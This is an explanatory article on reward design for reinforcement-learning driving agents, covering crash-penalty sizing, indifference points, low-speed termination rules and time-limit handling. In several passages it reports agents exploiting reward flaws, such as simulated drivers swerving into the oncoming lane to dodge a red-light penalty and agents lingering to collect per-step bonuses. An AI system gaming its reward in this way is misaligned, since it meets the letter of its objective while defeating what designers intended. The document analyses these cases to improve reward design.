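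The formula cannot immediately penalize a car that misbehaves while standing still, because its progress is zero and multiplying zero by a penalty factor still gives zero. Designers can extend the penalty over several steps so that it reduces the reward once the car moves again.

Jaeger and colleagues also wanted the drive with the highest possible reward to have the highest Driving Score. Finishing the route without an infraction is best on both measures. This requirement is sensible, but it only determines which drive ranks first. Their best agent still falls some way short of that drive, and what it learns also depends on how the reward formula ranks imperfect drives, including a crash against staying parked.

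### How well it worked

Increasing the mini-batch size from 256 to 1,024 steps ruined training with the Roach reward, but it raised the average Driving Score of agents trained with the simple reward from 21 to 38. The standard deviation fell from 11 points to 3 across the five training runs at each size.

Larger mini-batches allow many simulators to collect driving experience in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used this to increase training from 10 million steps to 300 million, which took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. The Driving Score rose from 31 to 64, starting at 31 rather than 38 because they had changed other parts of the setup in between. Route completion rose from 63 to 82 per cent, so much of the improvement must have come from fewer infractions. Because the experiment also raised the mini-batch size to 16,384 steps, it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra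 data.

The gap between CaRL's score of 64 and Roach's 22 reflects several changes at once. Roach ran with its original training settings and 10 million steps, and Jaeger and colleagues' preferred settings had already raised its score to 34. When each reward was used with the mini-batch size that suited it better, the new reward led by only 4 points. Its larger advantage seems to be that training keeps working as the mini-batch grows. The scaling experiment tested only the new reward, so the argument against using the Roach reward at that scale relies on its collapse at a mini-batch size of 1,024.

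CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver, still scored higher, at 73, but it knew in advance which type of dangerous situation was coming. CaRL drove 31 per cent faster on average. The design also worked on nuPlan after the researchers added a constant survival bonus at every step of training. CaRL scored about 91 out of 100 there with 500 million steps.

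These results come from simulators that gave the agent the exact position of everything around it. In CARLA, the researchers trained and tested the agent in the same towns, on seven types of dangerous situation and at speeds up to 80 km/h. It still missed motorway exits, and other cars hit it from behind when a car jumped a red light. The results may also depend on the learning algorithm, which adds up rewards over long stretches of a drive. The researchers expect that algorithms that learn from one step to the next could struggle with so few hints.

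*Shift & Drift* (2026) has since tested CaRL with disturbances added to the car's motion, and CaRL's performance declined gradually. Under the same kind of disturbance, a planner trained by imitating human drivers slowly drifted out of its lane and into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred. This is a good result for CaRL, but the test compares reinforcement learning with imitation, so it doesn't show how much the reward formula contributed.

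Other researchers have kept the many-part rewards that Jaeger and colleagues wanted to replace. Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, argue that the difficulty comes from asking an agent to learn everything at once. During training, they adjust the weights of the reward terms along with the difficulty of the routes. Their agent reached the goal in all 20 test drives on the longest routes, compared with 55 per cent without either schedule, and 5 and 10 per cent for two baseline agents. The test was small and did not include CaRL, but the result suggests that a sum of many terms can work if designers introduce the terms in a good order.

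### Reaching the next waypoint by the wrong lane

Limiting the supply of reward stops an agent from collecting the same points twice, but the agent can still look for a shortcut to them. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each driver had up to eight waypoints and earned 0.25 points for each one it reached. It lost up to 1 point for crossing a stop line at a red light.

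The stop lines covered only the lane entering the junction, so some drivers learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, pass beside the line and carry on to the next waypoint without a penalty. The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16 per cent to this manoeuvre. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the training rules, also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it is fully inside the junction. An earlier project, Gigaflow, had very few red-light violations with what seems to be a similar reward, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

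Their reward also has the same flaw as the bicycle's reward, on a tiny scale. A driver moving at 2.5 metres per second or more earns up to 0.00025 points per step for travelling in the direction of its lane, but this term doesn't penalise travelling against it. Circling for 40 seconds, the length of the longest episode, would earn about 0.03 points from this term. Reaching one waypoint earns eight times as much, so the flaw hardly matters when the term has so little weight.

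### Halfway on every trip

A progress reward that an agent can collect only once may still rank outcomes badly. Knox and colleagues recommend comparing a reward function's ranking of drives with people's. The two rankings can differ, as a hypothetical example shows. One policy stops halfway to the destination on every trip, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Over ten trips scored by route completion, both earn 500 points (10 × 50 and 5 × 100), so the reward ranks them equally even though people might not.

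The first policy strands all ten passengers, while the second takes five to their destinations and leaves five at home, where they can find another ride. Passengers would prefer the second, but CaRL's reward gives both policies the same undiscounted return if they commit no infractions, and both have an average Driving Score of 50.

A bonus of 100 points for arrival would separate the two policies, giving the first 500 points and the second 1,000. The designers could also use progress points only to guide learning and take them back when a drive ends short of the goal, provided that arrival earns its own reward. But stranding a passenger halfway would then earn the same reward as cancelling the trip, and most people would rather be at home than at the side of a road. To reflect that preference, the designers would have to give stranding a negative reward, and they could not work out its size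 from the distance travelled.

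## Setting the penalty for a crash

Designers have to choose how large a penalty to give for a crash. If the penalty is too small, a car earns more reward by driving and crashing than by staying parked. If it is too large, an agent early in training, when it still crashes often, earns the most by staying parked and so gets no practice at driving. A penalty that suits a fully trained agent may be far too large for one that is just starting to learn.

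### Parked, crashed or arrived

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, including one that designers can do on paper before training. Designers calculate the undiscounted sum of rewards for a car that stays parked, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, and a car that arrives. Knox and colleagues presume that people would rather leave a car idle than send it to a certain collision, so the parked car should score higher than the crashed one. The car that arrives should score highest.

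The reward that CARLA's developers published with the simulator in 2017 gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the other lane and 0.00002 points if a collision wrecks it. Knox and colleagues assume a 1-kilometre route and a speed of 60 km/h.

| Drive | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
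| Crashes halfway, in the other lane | 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 | 501 |
| Arrives | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash halfway also ends the drive, so the car misses the 500 points available on the second half, which gives it a strong incentive to avoid the crash if it can. But a car that is bound to crash halfway still earns 501 points more by setting off than by staying parked.

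Knox and colleagues could calculate these returns for nine rewards published between 2017 and 2020. Seven gave the crash a higher return than parking. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard, but the other six were for ordinary driving.

In some of these rewards, the penalty for a crash is tiny compared with the reward for driving. Under the target-speed reward of Toromanoff and colleagues, a crash loses 1 point, the same amount a car earns for one step at the correct speed, so the car that crashes halfway scores 599 and the parked car 25. *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) deducts 50 points for a crash, but a parked car loses far more for being slow. By its six-minute time limit, the parked car has a return of about −3,711, compared with 175 for the car that crashes. Penalising idleness gets cars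 moving, but it also makes crashing more attractive relative to staying parked.

All seven rewards still rank arriving first, so an agent that can arrive safely has an incentive to do so. The wrong ranking matters when the agent cannot arrive safely and has to choose between a likely crash and staying put. Failing the test therefore does not mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose.

### How many crashes a reward function accepts

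The other two rewards put the three drives in the right order. That still leaves open how much risk of a crash they accept for the sake of arriving. Knox and colleagues measure this with the indifference point, the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrived}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crashed}}$$

Here G is the return of each drive. Solving for p gives

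$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crashed}}}{G_{\text{arrived}} - G_{\text{crashed}}}$$

One of the two rewards comes from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross junctions. The car loses 0.01 points at each step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. A parked car waits out the 20-second limit, which is 100 steps, and ends with −1. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, so it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway across earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. The indifference point is then

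$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835$$

A successful attempt returns 0.8, a failed one −10.1, and staying parked −1, so driving has the higher expected return only if the car succeeds in more than 83.5 per cent of its attempts. At an 80 per cent success rate, the expected return from driving is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 10.1 = −1.38, so the car should stay parked. At 90 per cent it is −0.29, so the car should drive.

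Discounting raises this threshold. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Isele and colleagues used in training, the parked car's return rises to about −0.63, because many of its small losses come late, while the return from a successful crossing falls to about 0.64. The threshold becomes 87 per cent, so a learner that crosses successfully 85 per cent of the time would earn more by staying parked, although without discounting it would earn more by driving.

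A success rate is hard to compare between a short junction and a long route, so Knox and colleagues convert it to distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash, and the drive that ends in the crash adds half a route. If a full route is L kilometres long, then

$$\text{kilometres per crash} = L\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)$$

The junction crossing is about 20 metres long, so its reward breaks even at (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 kilometres per crash. Any car that averages more than about 110 metres between crashes therefore gets more reward from driving than from parking.

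The stricter of the two rewards comes from *LeTS-Drive* (2019), which trained a car to drive through crowds. The car loses 0.1 points per step, another 0.1 whenever it changes speed, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. On a 40-metre route at an average of 1.35 metres per second, roughly walking pace, the return is about −2,342 for crashing halfway, −31 for arriving, and −120 for staying parked for two minutes. The indifference point, where driving and staying parked have the same expected return, is a 96.2 per cent chance of arriving, or one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

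Both the preprint and the journal version of the paper by Knox and colleagues print the crash return as −515.71. This must be an error, because the formula gives about −2,342, which leads to the 1.02 kilometres they report, while the printed value would give about 0.2 kilometres. The result also depends on the assumed speed. At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a collision would be 100,500 points, so this reward penalizes fast crashes much more heavily than the single figure suggests.

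For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated that legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would crash roughly once every 2,000 kilometres. They took police-reported crashes for that age group and multiplied the risk by 37 to allow for alcohol. Under all nine rewards, driving would still earn more than parking for a car that crashed this often. Under the *LeTS-Drive* reward, the same would be true even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often.

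This comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions, and a simulated junction has more hazards in 20 metres than most real roads do. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for a lot of error.

### What a realistic penalty would require

The junction reward shows how far the penalty would have to rise. If the collision penalty is P and everything else stays the same, the indifference point is (P − 0.9)/(P + 0.9).

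| Penalty for a collision | Success rate needed before driving beats parking | Distance per crash at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11 m |
| 10 (as published) | 83.5% | 111 m |
| 100 | 98.2% | 1.1 km |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 11 km |
| 180,000 | 99.999% | 2,000 km |

The penalty would have to be 18,000 times its published size to match even the drunk teenager. A learner would then earn more by driving than by not driving only if it crashed less than once in 100,000 crossings.

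The time limit also affects this standard. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 at junctions with an obstructed view. A car that stays parked until time runs out then loses 3 points instead of 1, and if a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the required success rate falls from 83.5 to 65 per cent. Designers can therefore relax the safety standard without changing the crash penalty, and they may not notice.

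### CaRL under the same test

Jaeger and colleagues do not publish the three returns for CaRL's 2025 reward, but the returns can be calculated from their formula. Completing a full route earns 100 points, and a collision subtracts 1 point and ends the drive. The drive also ends, with no penalty, if the car does not move for 90 seconds.

| Drive (no lesser faults) | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
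| Stays parked | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 50 − 1 | 49 |
| Arrives | 100 − 0 | 100 |

CaRL's reward therefore fails the test too. Even a car that crashed halfway through every trip would score more than a parked one. On a 1-kilometre route, the penalty would have to be about 200,000 points, instead of 1, to require 2,000 kilometres per crash.

Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that it doesn't discourage an agent from driving early in training. With a penalty of 10 instead of 1, an inexperienced agent that crashed after 20 metres of a 1-kilometre route would score 8 points less than a parked car rather than 1 point more, and the algorithm would tend to make it drive less.

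CARLA's Driving Score fails the same test. Under its current formula, a car that hits a pedestrian halfway along its route and then stops scores 25, while a car that stays parked scores 0. An agent trained to do well on this benchmark has little reason to learn when not to drive, whereas human drivers sometimes stay home in severe weather.

CaRL deters crashes mostly through the reward that a crashed car can no longer collect. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway scores 51 points fewer than one that arrives, and 50 of those points are lost progress. Discounting weakens this deterrent. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, with ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, all the future progress on a 1-kilometre route is worth only about 4.6 points at any moment. In training, a car that crashes therefore loses about 5.6 points.

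*MILER* (2026), which builds on CaRL's code to train cars for unstructured surroundings, uses a discount factor of 1 because, it says, an agent with unlimited time to collect its reward has less reason to rush or take risks. Without discounting, lost progress counts in full, but *MILER* notes that training becomes harder.

In CaRL's version for the nuPlan simulator, drives last exactly 15 seconds, and agents that could finish the route early drove aggressively because they had no reward left to lose afterwards. Jaeger and colleagues therefore made 60 of the 100 available points a bonus for surviving, spread evenly over the drive, and left 40 for progress. A car that stops at once and survives to the end gets about 60 points. One that crashes halfway gets 0.4 × 49 + 30 = 49.6, and one that arrives gets 100. This reward ranks the three drives correctly, with an indifference point of about 21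 per cent. That is still very lenient, but it shows that a reward can pass the test without a larger crash penalty if staying safe earns points.

### Would a realistic penalty stop the car learning?

The main objection to realistic crash penalties is that an agent that still drives badly would learn to stay parked permanently. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they reject lowering the penalty as the solution, because whether a given penalty keeps an agent from driving depends on how well it drives at the time.

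Under the junction reward, a learner that succeeds 80 per cent of the time stays parked if the penalty for a crash is 10, but sets off if it is 8. If the designers keep the penalty at 8 only because it got the learner moving, they also set the standard for the finished car at one crash every 89 metres.

#### Starting from a policy that can drive

Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives passably, which allows a larger penalty. A car that succeeds in 99 per cent of its junction crossings would keep driving with any penalty up to about 179, compared with 8 for the learner at 80 per cent, but this is still far short of 180,000.

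There is some evidence that imitation can get a car moving even when the reward favours standing still. Lu and colleagues (2023) used a reward that penalises collisions and leaving the road but gives nothing for progress. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under this reward is to stay still for ever. Jaeger and colleagues say the car learned to drive anyway because its training also included copying human drivers, and because the traffic was a recording, so other cars would run into it if it stood still.

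The example does not show how much each of these contributed. It also differs from what Knox and colleagues propose, because the agent copied the human examples while it was also learning by reinforcement. And if only the human examples give the agent an incentive to make progress, the reward no longer describes what the designers want from a drive.

#### Raising the penalty gradually

One way to apply the temporary shaping that Knox and colleagues recommend is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Once the penalty reaches that value, the agent is training on the true reward, so the best policy is the one the designers intended.

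Parking can become the better choice again if the penalty rises faster than the learner's skill. In the table of penalties, raising the junction penalty from 10 to 100 raises the required success rate from 83.5 to 98.2 per cent. A learner that has reached only 90 per cent by then would earn more reward by parking.

*MILER* starts with reduced penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, and raises them linearly over the first 2 per cent of training. This is meant to keep the policy from settling on standing still, which can look like the safest option. In a run of 300 million steps, the length of CaRL's, the penalties would reach full size after 6 million steps.

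*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) makes the change last longer and also changes the progress reward. It multiplies the penalties for collisions and leaving the road by 1 + (λ − 1)ρ and the progress reward by 1 − ρ, where λ is greater than 1 and ρ rises from 0 to 1 over the schedule. With λ = 3, the penalties have doubled and the progress reward has halved by the midpoint. By the end, the penalties have tripled and progress earns nothing. Both changes raise the success rate needed for driving to beat parking, so that rate rises faster than it would with a rising penalty alone.

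These two papers explain why their designers chose a schedule, which is weaker evidence than measuring its effect. *CuRLA* (Uppuluri, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does compare three agents. The first trained in CARLA for 3,500 episodes, with other traffic and a collision penalty introduced only after the first 1,500. The second had traffic from the start but the same late penalty. The third, based on an earlier project, had no collision penalty.

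| Agent | Average speed in training | Average speed in evaluation | Laps completed in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late traffic and late penalty | 22 km/h | 6 km/h | about 0.3 |
| Late penalty only | 20 km/h | 5 km/h | about 0.25 |
| No collision penalty | 14 km/h | 4 km/h | about 0.3 |

The late penalty did not make the cars stop driving, but it was mild. A collision subtracts at most 1 point, the same as the maximum reward for one step, and does not end the drive. The first two agents also had a new speed reward that rewarded them more for approaching 60 km/h, which probably explains why they were faster. Uppuluri and colleagues compare the agents by distance and speed and report no collision rates, so their results do not show whether the late penalty made the cars safer.

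Rewards for success also need checking when training follows a schedule. Saleem and Kim introduce their penalty for running red lights in the second stage of training and raise it gradually. They also multiply the bonus for reaching the goal by 1 + 0.4k at stage k, a 29 per cent rise from the first stage to the second. Unless the crash penalty grows too, a larger bonus makes the agent more willing to risk a crash. Their test with and without schedules changed the routes and the rewards together, so it cannot show what the gradual penalty contributed.

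#### Capping the penalty at a share of earlier reward

A third approach ties the penalty to the reward earned so far. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* sets the penalty for a collision at 20 points or half the reward earned in that drive, whichever is less. The car earns 1 point per metre, so the penalty is 5 points after 10 metres and 15 points after 30. From 40 metres on, it is 20 points. The penalty for running a red light works the same way, but is capped at 30 per cent of the reward earned.

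With the cap, the crash penalty grows as the car learns to drive further, so nobody has to schedule the increase. Early in training, a car that crashes within a few metres receives only a small penalty. A car that crashes always keeps at least half the reward it has earned, so a single collision can never leave it with less reward than if it had stayed parked.

This is also the cap's weakness, because crashing can never score lower than staying parked. On a 500-metre route, a car that crashes halfway and gets no further keeps 230 points, while a parked car gets 0. Designers who want the finished car to stay parked when a trip is dangerous would have to remove the cap later in training. The paper's experiments compare ways of exploring, so they do not show how much the cap helped.

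#### Training with many penalties at once

Designers can also put off choosing a penalty until after training. Sisask and colleagues, who trained simulated drivers on a map of Tartu, draw a collision coefficient C at random between 0 and 1 and give it to the policy as an input. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second is then C × (1 + 0.1v) points. A driver whose coefficient is close to 0 loses few points if it crashes while trying to drive. All drivers share one policy, so what it learns from these low-penalty drivers can presumably help those with higher coefficients.

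After training, the designers can set C to the level of caution they want, within limits. A driver with eight waypoints can earn 2 points by reaching them all. If it crashes at 10 metres per second after reaching four, it scores 1 − 2C, which is worse than parking only when C is above 0.5. Even at the maximum, C = 1, driving scores higher on average than parking once the driver succeeds in more than a third of its attempts. A realistic penalty would require a much higher maximum.

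The method may also need more training data, because the policy has to learn many driving styles instead of one. Jaeger and colleagues raise this concern about Gigaflow, the earlier project whose design Sisask and colleagues follow. Gigaflow used about a trillion steps of experience, while a version of CaRL used a billion and reached a similar score on nuPlan, 93.1 against 93.8. The two projects differ in many other ways, including how they count steps, so the random penalties may account for only a small part of the difference in training steps.

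## Deciding when an episode ends

A driving agent learns to avoid crashes partly because a crash ends the episode and cuts off all further reward. But if the rest of the drive would mostly have brought penalties, crashing avoids them and may earn a higher return than driving on.

Termination conditions shape the objective as much as the reward formula does. Knox and colleagues count them as part of the problem specification, along with the reward function, discount factor and time step length. They ask researchers to publish and explain all four, because a missing description may mean that nobody thought the choice through.

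### A constant on every step

Suppose designers add the same number c to the reward at every step. A drive of T steps then gains an extra

$$c\,T \;\text{ without discounting, or }\; c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} \;\text{ with a discount factor } \gamma$$

If every drive lasts equally long, adding a constant to the reward at each time step doesn't affect which drives score higher, because it changes every drive's total by the same amount. But if the car can affect how long the drive lasts, a positive constant favours longer drives and a negative one favours ending early.

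Designers often make the per-step reward a negative constant to hurry the car along. Suppose the reward is −0.1 per step, the penalty for a crash is 10, and the car is 200 steps from its goal. Driving to the goal loses 20 points and crashing at once loses 10, so crashing gives the higher return unless the reward for arriving is more than 10. An unreliable driver needs a larger arrival reward. If the car has an even chance of arriving and otherwise crashes halfway, it loses 20 points either way before any arrival reward, so that reward must be more than 20 for the attempt to be better than crashing at once.

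Discounting can remove this incentive. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, the 200 small penalties add up to only 8.7 points, less than the crash penalty. At 0.999 they add up to 18.1, and crashing again scores better if arrival earns no reward. An endless series of such penalties would add up to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points at 0.99 and 100 at 0.999. A crash penalty of at least that size makes an early crash pointless, so designers who raise the discount factor may have to raise the crash penalty too.

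Rewards for correct speed often include a positive constant that offsets the penalty for driving at the wrong speed. An invented example shows how much the constant's size matters. A car drives a 1,000-metre route with a desired speed of 10 metres per second and receives one reward per second. Each reward is the constant minus a penalty, which is the speed error divided by the desired speed, so the penalty for standing still is 1. The drive ends when the car arrives or after 200 seconds.

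| Constant | Drives at 10 m/s | Drives at 5 m/s | Stays parked | Ends the drive at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100 | −200 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Without a constant in the reward, even a perfect drive earns no more than ending the episode immediately. Any imperfect drive earns less, so only a crash penalty or an arrival reward can keep the car on the road. With a constant of 1.5, the slow drive earns more than the correct one, and a parked car collects 100 points without risk. With a constant of 1, each reward is proportional to the distance covered, so both speeds earn the same total and only discounting favours the faster car.

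*Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) includes a constant of +1 per step in its reward for keeping to a desired speed. Flow, a traffic simulator whose traffic-control project is a worked example in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), bases its constant on the desired speed. Both rewards give a stationary car about zero, which is sensible. The target-speed reward of Toromanoff and colleagues also has a constant of 1, but at a desired speed of 30 km/h it subtracts only 0.75 for standing still, so the parked car earned points.

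The early crash above is only a calculated example, but researchers have observed agents lingering. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained agents on simulated movement tasks, some of which pay a bonus for every step the agent stays "alive". One agent, trained without discounting and without information about the time left, learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

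### Ending drives that are too slow

The common fix for cars that stand still is to end the episode when the car is too slow, often with a penalty. El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist*, did this in a racing simulator. They gave the car about 100 steps to accelerate, then ended the episode if its speed dropped to 5 km/h. They were concerned that an agent might otherwise settle in a local optimum, stuck on the track or beside it.

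They also tested how such rules affect learning. Agents learned the track fastest when neither getting stuck nor leaving the track ended the episode. Ending episodes when the car got stuck slowed learning, ending them when it left the track slowed it more, and doing both slowed it most. But the researchers discuss learning time in episodes, and episodes that don't end early contain much more driving, so the order might change if they counted steps. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether the rule against getting stuck frees stuck cars, which was its purpose.

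Later projects used different thresholds. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trained a car on a CARLA highway. After the first ten seconds, the drive ends if the car's speed is below 0.02 metres per second, with a penalty of 100 points, the same as for a collision. *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) ends a CARLA drive after ten seconds below 1 km/h. CaRL's 90-second rule, which carries no penalty, uses a threshold of 0.1 metres per second.

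All of these rules permit a car to crawl just above the threshold:

| Rule | Speed threshold | Distance covered in a minute at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| El Sallab and colleagues | 5 km/h | 83 m |
| Khanzada and Kwon | 1 km/h | 17 m |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 0.1 m/s | 6 m |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.02 m/s | 1.2 m |

If a rule ends the episode only after an unbroken period of low speed, a car can move even less without triggering it. Under CaRL's rule, a car could stand still for 89 seconds, then reset the timer by rolling forward briefly.

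Whether crawling scores better than driving depends on the rest of the reward. Apart from the two penalties, the car in Sun and colleagues' study earns 1 point per metre along the highway and loses a little for steering. A car that stands still therefore ends with −100, while one that crawls at 0.03 metres per second earns 1.8 points in a minute. A learner that drives off and crashes after 50 metres gets 50 − 100 = −50. Until it can cover about 102 metres before crashing, it scores higher by crawling. These figures are calculated from the formula, and the researchers do not describe this behaviour.

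Khanzada and Kwon's reward heavily penalises crawling. At every step, the car loses 1 point for each metre per second between its speed and the target of 5 metres per second, and there are 20 steps per second. A car that crawls at just over 1 km/h until the 2,000-step limit loses about 9,400 points for its speed error, more than it can earn back by travelling 28 metres.

But the same reward penalizes a quick crash less than staying parked. A parked car loses 5 points per step for its speed error and 2 more for being slow, then 50 on the step that ends the drive. Over ten seconds this comes to about 1,450 points. A car that collides loses 500, and the drive ends there. An agent that cannot yet drive properly would therefore lose less by hitting something within the first few seconds than by waiting for the low-speed rule to end the drive. An agent that can drive does better by making steady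 progress at the target speed, which avoids these losses, and reaching the goal, which earns 200 points.

The example also shows that ending a drive does not always punish the car. Without the low-speed rule, the parked car would lose 7 points per step until the time limit, for a total of 14,000. The rule saves it about nine-tenths of that loss. If the reward per step is positive, a car that stands still loses future reward when the drive ends early, so the rule deters standing still even without a penalty. If the reward per step is negative, the rule needs a penalty large enough to replace the losses the car avoids.

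#### Stops that a car should make

A speed threshold alone cannot distinguish a stuck car from one that is waiting properly. The racing rule works because a racing car has no reason to drop to 5 km/h. Khanzada and Kwon trained their car alone on the road, so it never had to queue. In city traffic, their rule would end the episode while the car waited at a 30-second red light, which would give the agent a reason to keep rolling towards the junction. The highway rule has the same problem in a traffic jam.

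Designers can allow for proper stops by waiting longer before ending the episode. CaRL's 90-second limit should be longer than most red lights, but a car can also sit through a short green light in that time, as some cars trained with the Roach reward did.

Toromanoff and colleagues considered why the car had stopped. Their rule against getting stuck for no reason exempts cars waiting at a red light or behind an obstacle. This protects a car in a queue but still catches one that stays put on an open road. However, the exemption could also let a car wait indefinitely behind a broken-down vehicle without ever trying to pass it. The rule also depends on the simulator detecting every light and obstacle. If it misses a pedestrian, the car loses a point for stopping correctly.

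### Deadlines and training cutoffs

Most training drives also have a time limit. It may be a deadline that belongs to the task, like a delivery that is worthless after noon, or a cutoff used only for training, because short drives from many starting points give the agent more varied experience. Pardo and colleagues show that the two need different treatment.

A deadline can make risky driving optimal. In one example, a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and earns 1 point for reaching it. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, but also a 10 per cent chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The figures below assume that the car otherwise stays where it is. With unlimited time and no discounting, the car should never overtake, because staying in the queue always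 gets it to the exit eventually, while overtaking all the way succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. With ten steps left, staying in the queue succeeds about 1 per cent of the time and overtaking all the way about 26 per cent.

To choose between safe and dangerous moves, the agent needs to know how much time is left, so Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to its observations. With this information, the agent learned to adapt its overtaking to the time and distance left. Agents without it learned fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves that varied with the random seed.

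For a cutoff, the agent should learn to drive as if the journey continued. A passenger's trip does not end because a simulator resets after 2,000 steps. The difficulty lies in how learning algorithms estimate the reward ahead. Many of them update the estimate for the current situation towards a target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

where r is the reward just received and v̂(s′) is the estimated future reward from the next situation. After a crash or an arrival there is no future reward, so the target is only r. A common mistake is to use r alone after a cutoff too, which teaches the agent that the world stopped there.

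The size of the distortion is easy to work out for a simple case. A car drives perfectly on an endless road, earns 1 point per step and has a discount factor of 0.99, so its future reward is worth 100 points. Training cuts each drive off after 200 steps, and every stretch of road looks the same to the car. From its point of view, each step has a 1-in-200 chance of being the last. If the algorithm treats cutoffs as endings, the estimate settles at

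$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.995} \approx 67$$

The agent now underestimates the value of good driving by a third, so it also underestimates how much it would lose in a crash. For a parked car that loses 0.1 points per step, the estimate is −6.7 instead of −10, so staying parked looks less bad than it is. With a cutoff after 1,000 steps, the estimate for good driving would be 91, so the error matters most in short drives.

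Pardo and colleagues correct this with partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps the term γ v̂(s′) at a cutoff and drops it only at true endings. On a small grid, they showed that what an agent learns from the same rewards depends on how the time limit is treated. Reaching one goal earned 50 points and reaching another earned 20, each move subtracted 1 point, standing still had no penalty, and episodes lasted three steps.

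| How the agent handled the three-step limit | What it learned |
|---|---|
| As a true ending, with no clock | Head for the nearest goal, even with too little time to reach it |
| As a deadline, with a clock | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stand still |
| As a cutoff, with bootstrapping | Head for the goal worth most |

The second and third agents both behave correctly, but for different tasks. The difference was greater for a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. With a clock, it learned to leap at the end of the episode to gain a little extra distance, then fall over. When it was trained with bootstrapping instead, in episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. A car trained with a clock could learn to take risks in the last seconds of an episode that make no sense on a real journey.

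Jaeger and colleagues give the part of CaRL that estimates future reward the time left, the time until the 90-second rule takes effect and the length of the remaining route. This part isn't needed after training. The policy receives none of this information. In their test, adding the information changed the average Driving Score from 42 to 41 and route completion from 93 to 94 per cent, both within the variation between training runs. It may matter more where drives are shorter or rewards near the end are larger.

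The distinction also applies to low-speed rules. In their rebuilt version of Think2Drive, Jaeger and colleagues stop a drive if the car has not exceeded 0.1 metres per second in the last 100 seconds, but they record this as a cutoff. An algorithm that bootstraps at cutoffs still counts the reward the stationary car would have earned if the drive had continued, so the rule saves simulator time but does not make standing still less attractive.

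### The survival bonus in nuPlan

CaRL's survival bonus in the nuPlan simulator also adds the same positive amount to the reward at every step. Without it, a car that finished its route before the 15 seconds were up lost only 1 point by crashing afterwards, and Jaeger and colleagues saw their agents drive aggressively.

Treating the 15 seconds as a cutoff would not have solved this, because a car that has finished its route can earn nothing more for progress, even if the run continues. Ending each training run on arrival would not have helped either, because collisions after arrival still count in the benchmark, and the whole run scores zero if the car causes one.

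With the bonus, the reward for each step is

$$r_t^* = (1 - s)\,r_t + \frac{100\,s}{N}$$

where r_t is the ordinary reward, N is the 150 steps in a run, and s is the share of the points that the car gets for surviving. With s = 0.6, each step adds 0.4 points. A car that finishes early and crashes after ten seconds now gets 0.4 × 99 + 100 × 0.4 = 79.6 points, compared with 100 if it stays safe.

This constant does not reward delay, because the run cannot last longer than 15 seconds. Its only effect is that a crash loses the car 0.4 points for each step that remains. In CARLA, where drives can last for minutes, the same constant would reward slow driving. Taking 100 seconds longer would add 400 points, ten times the 40 that the formula gives for completing the route.

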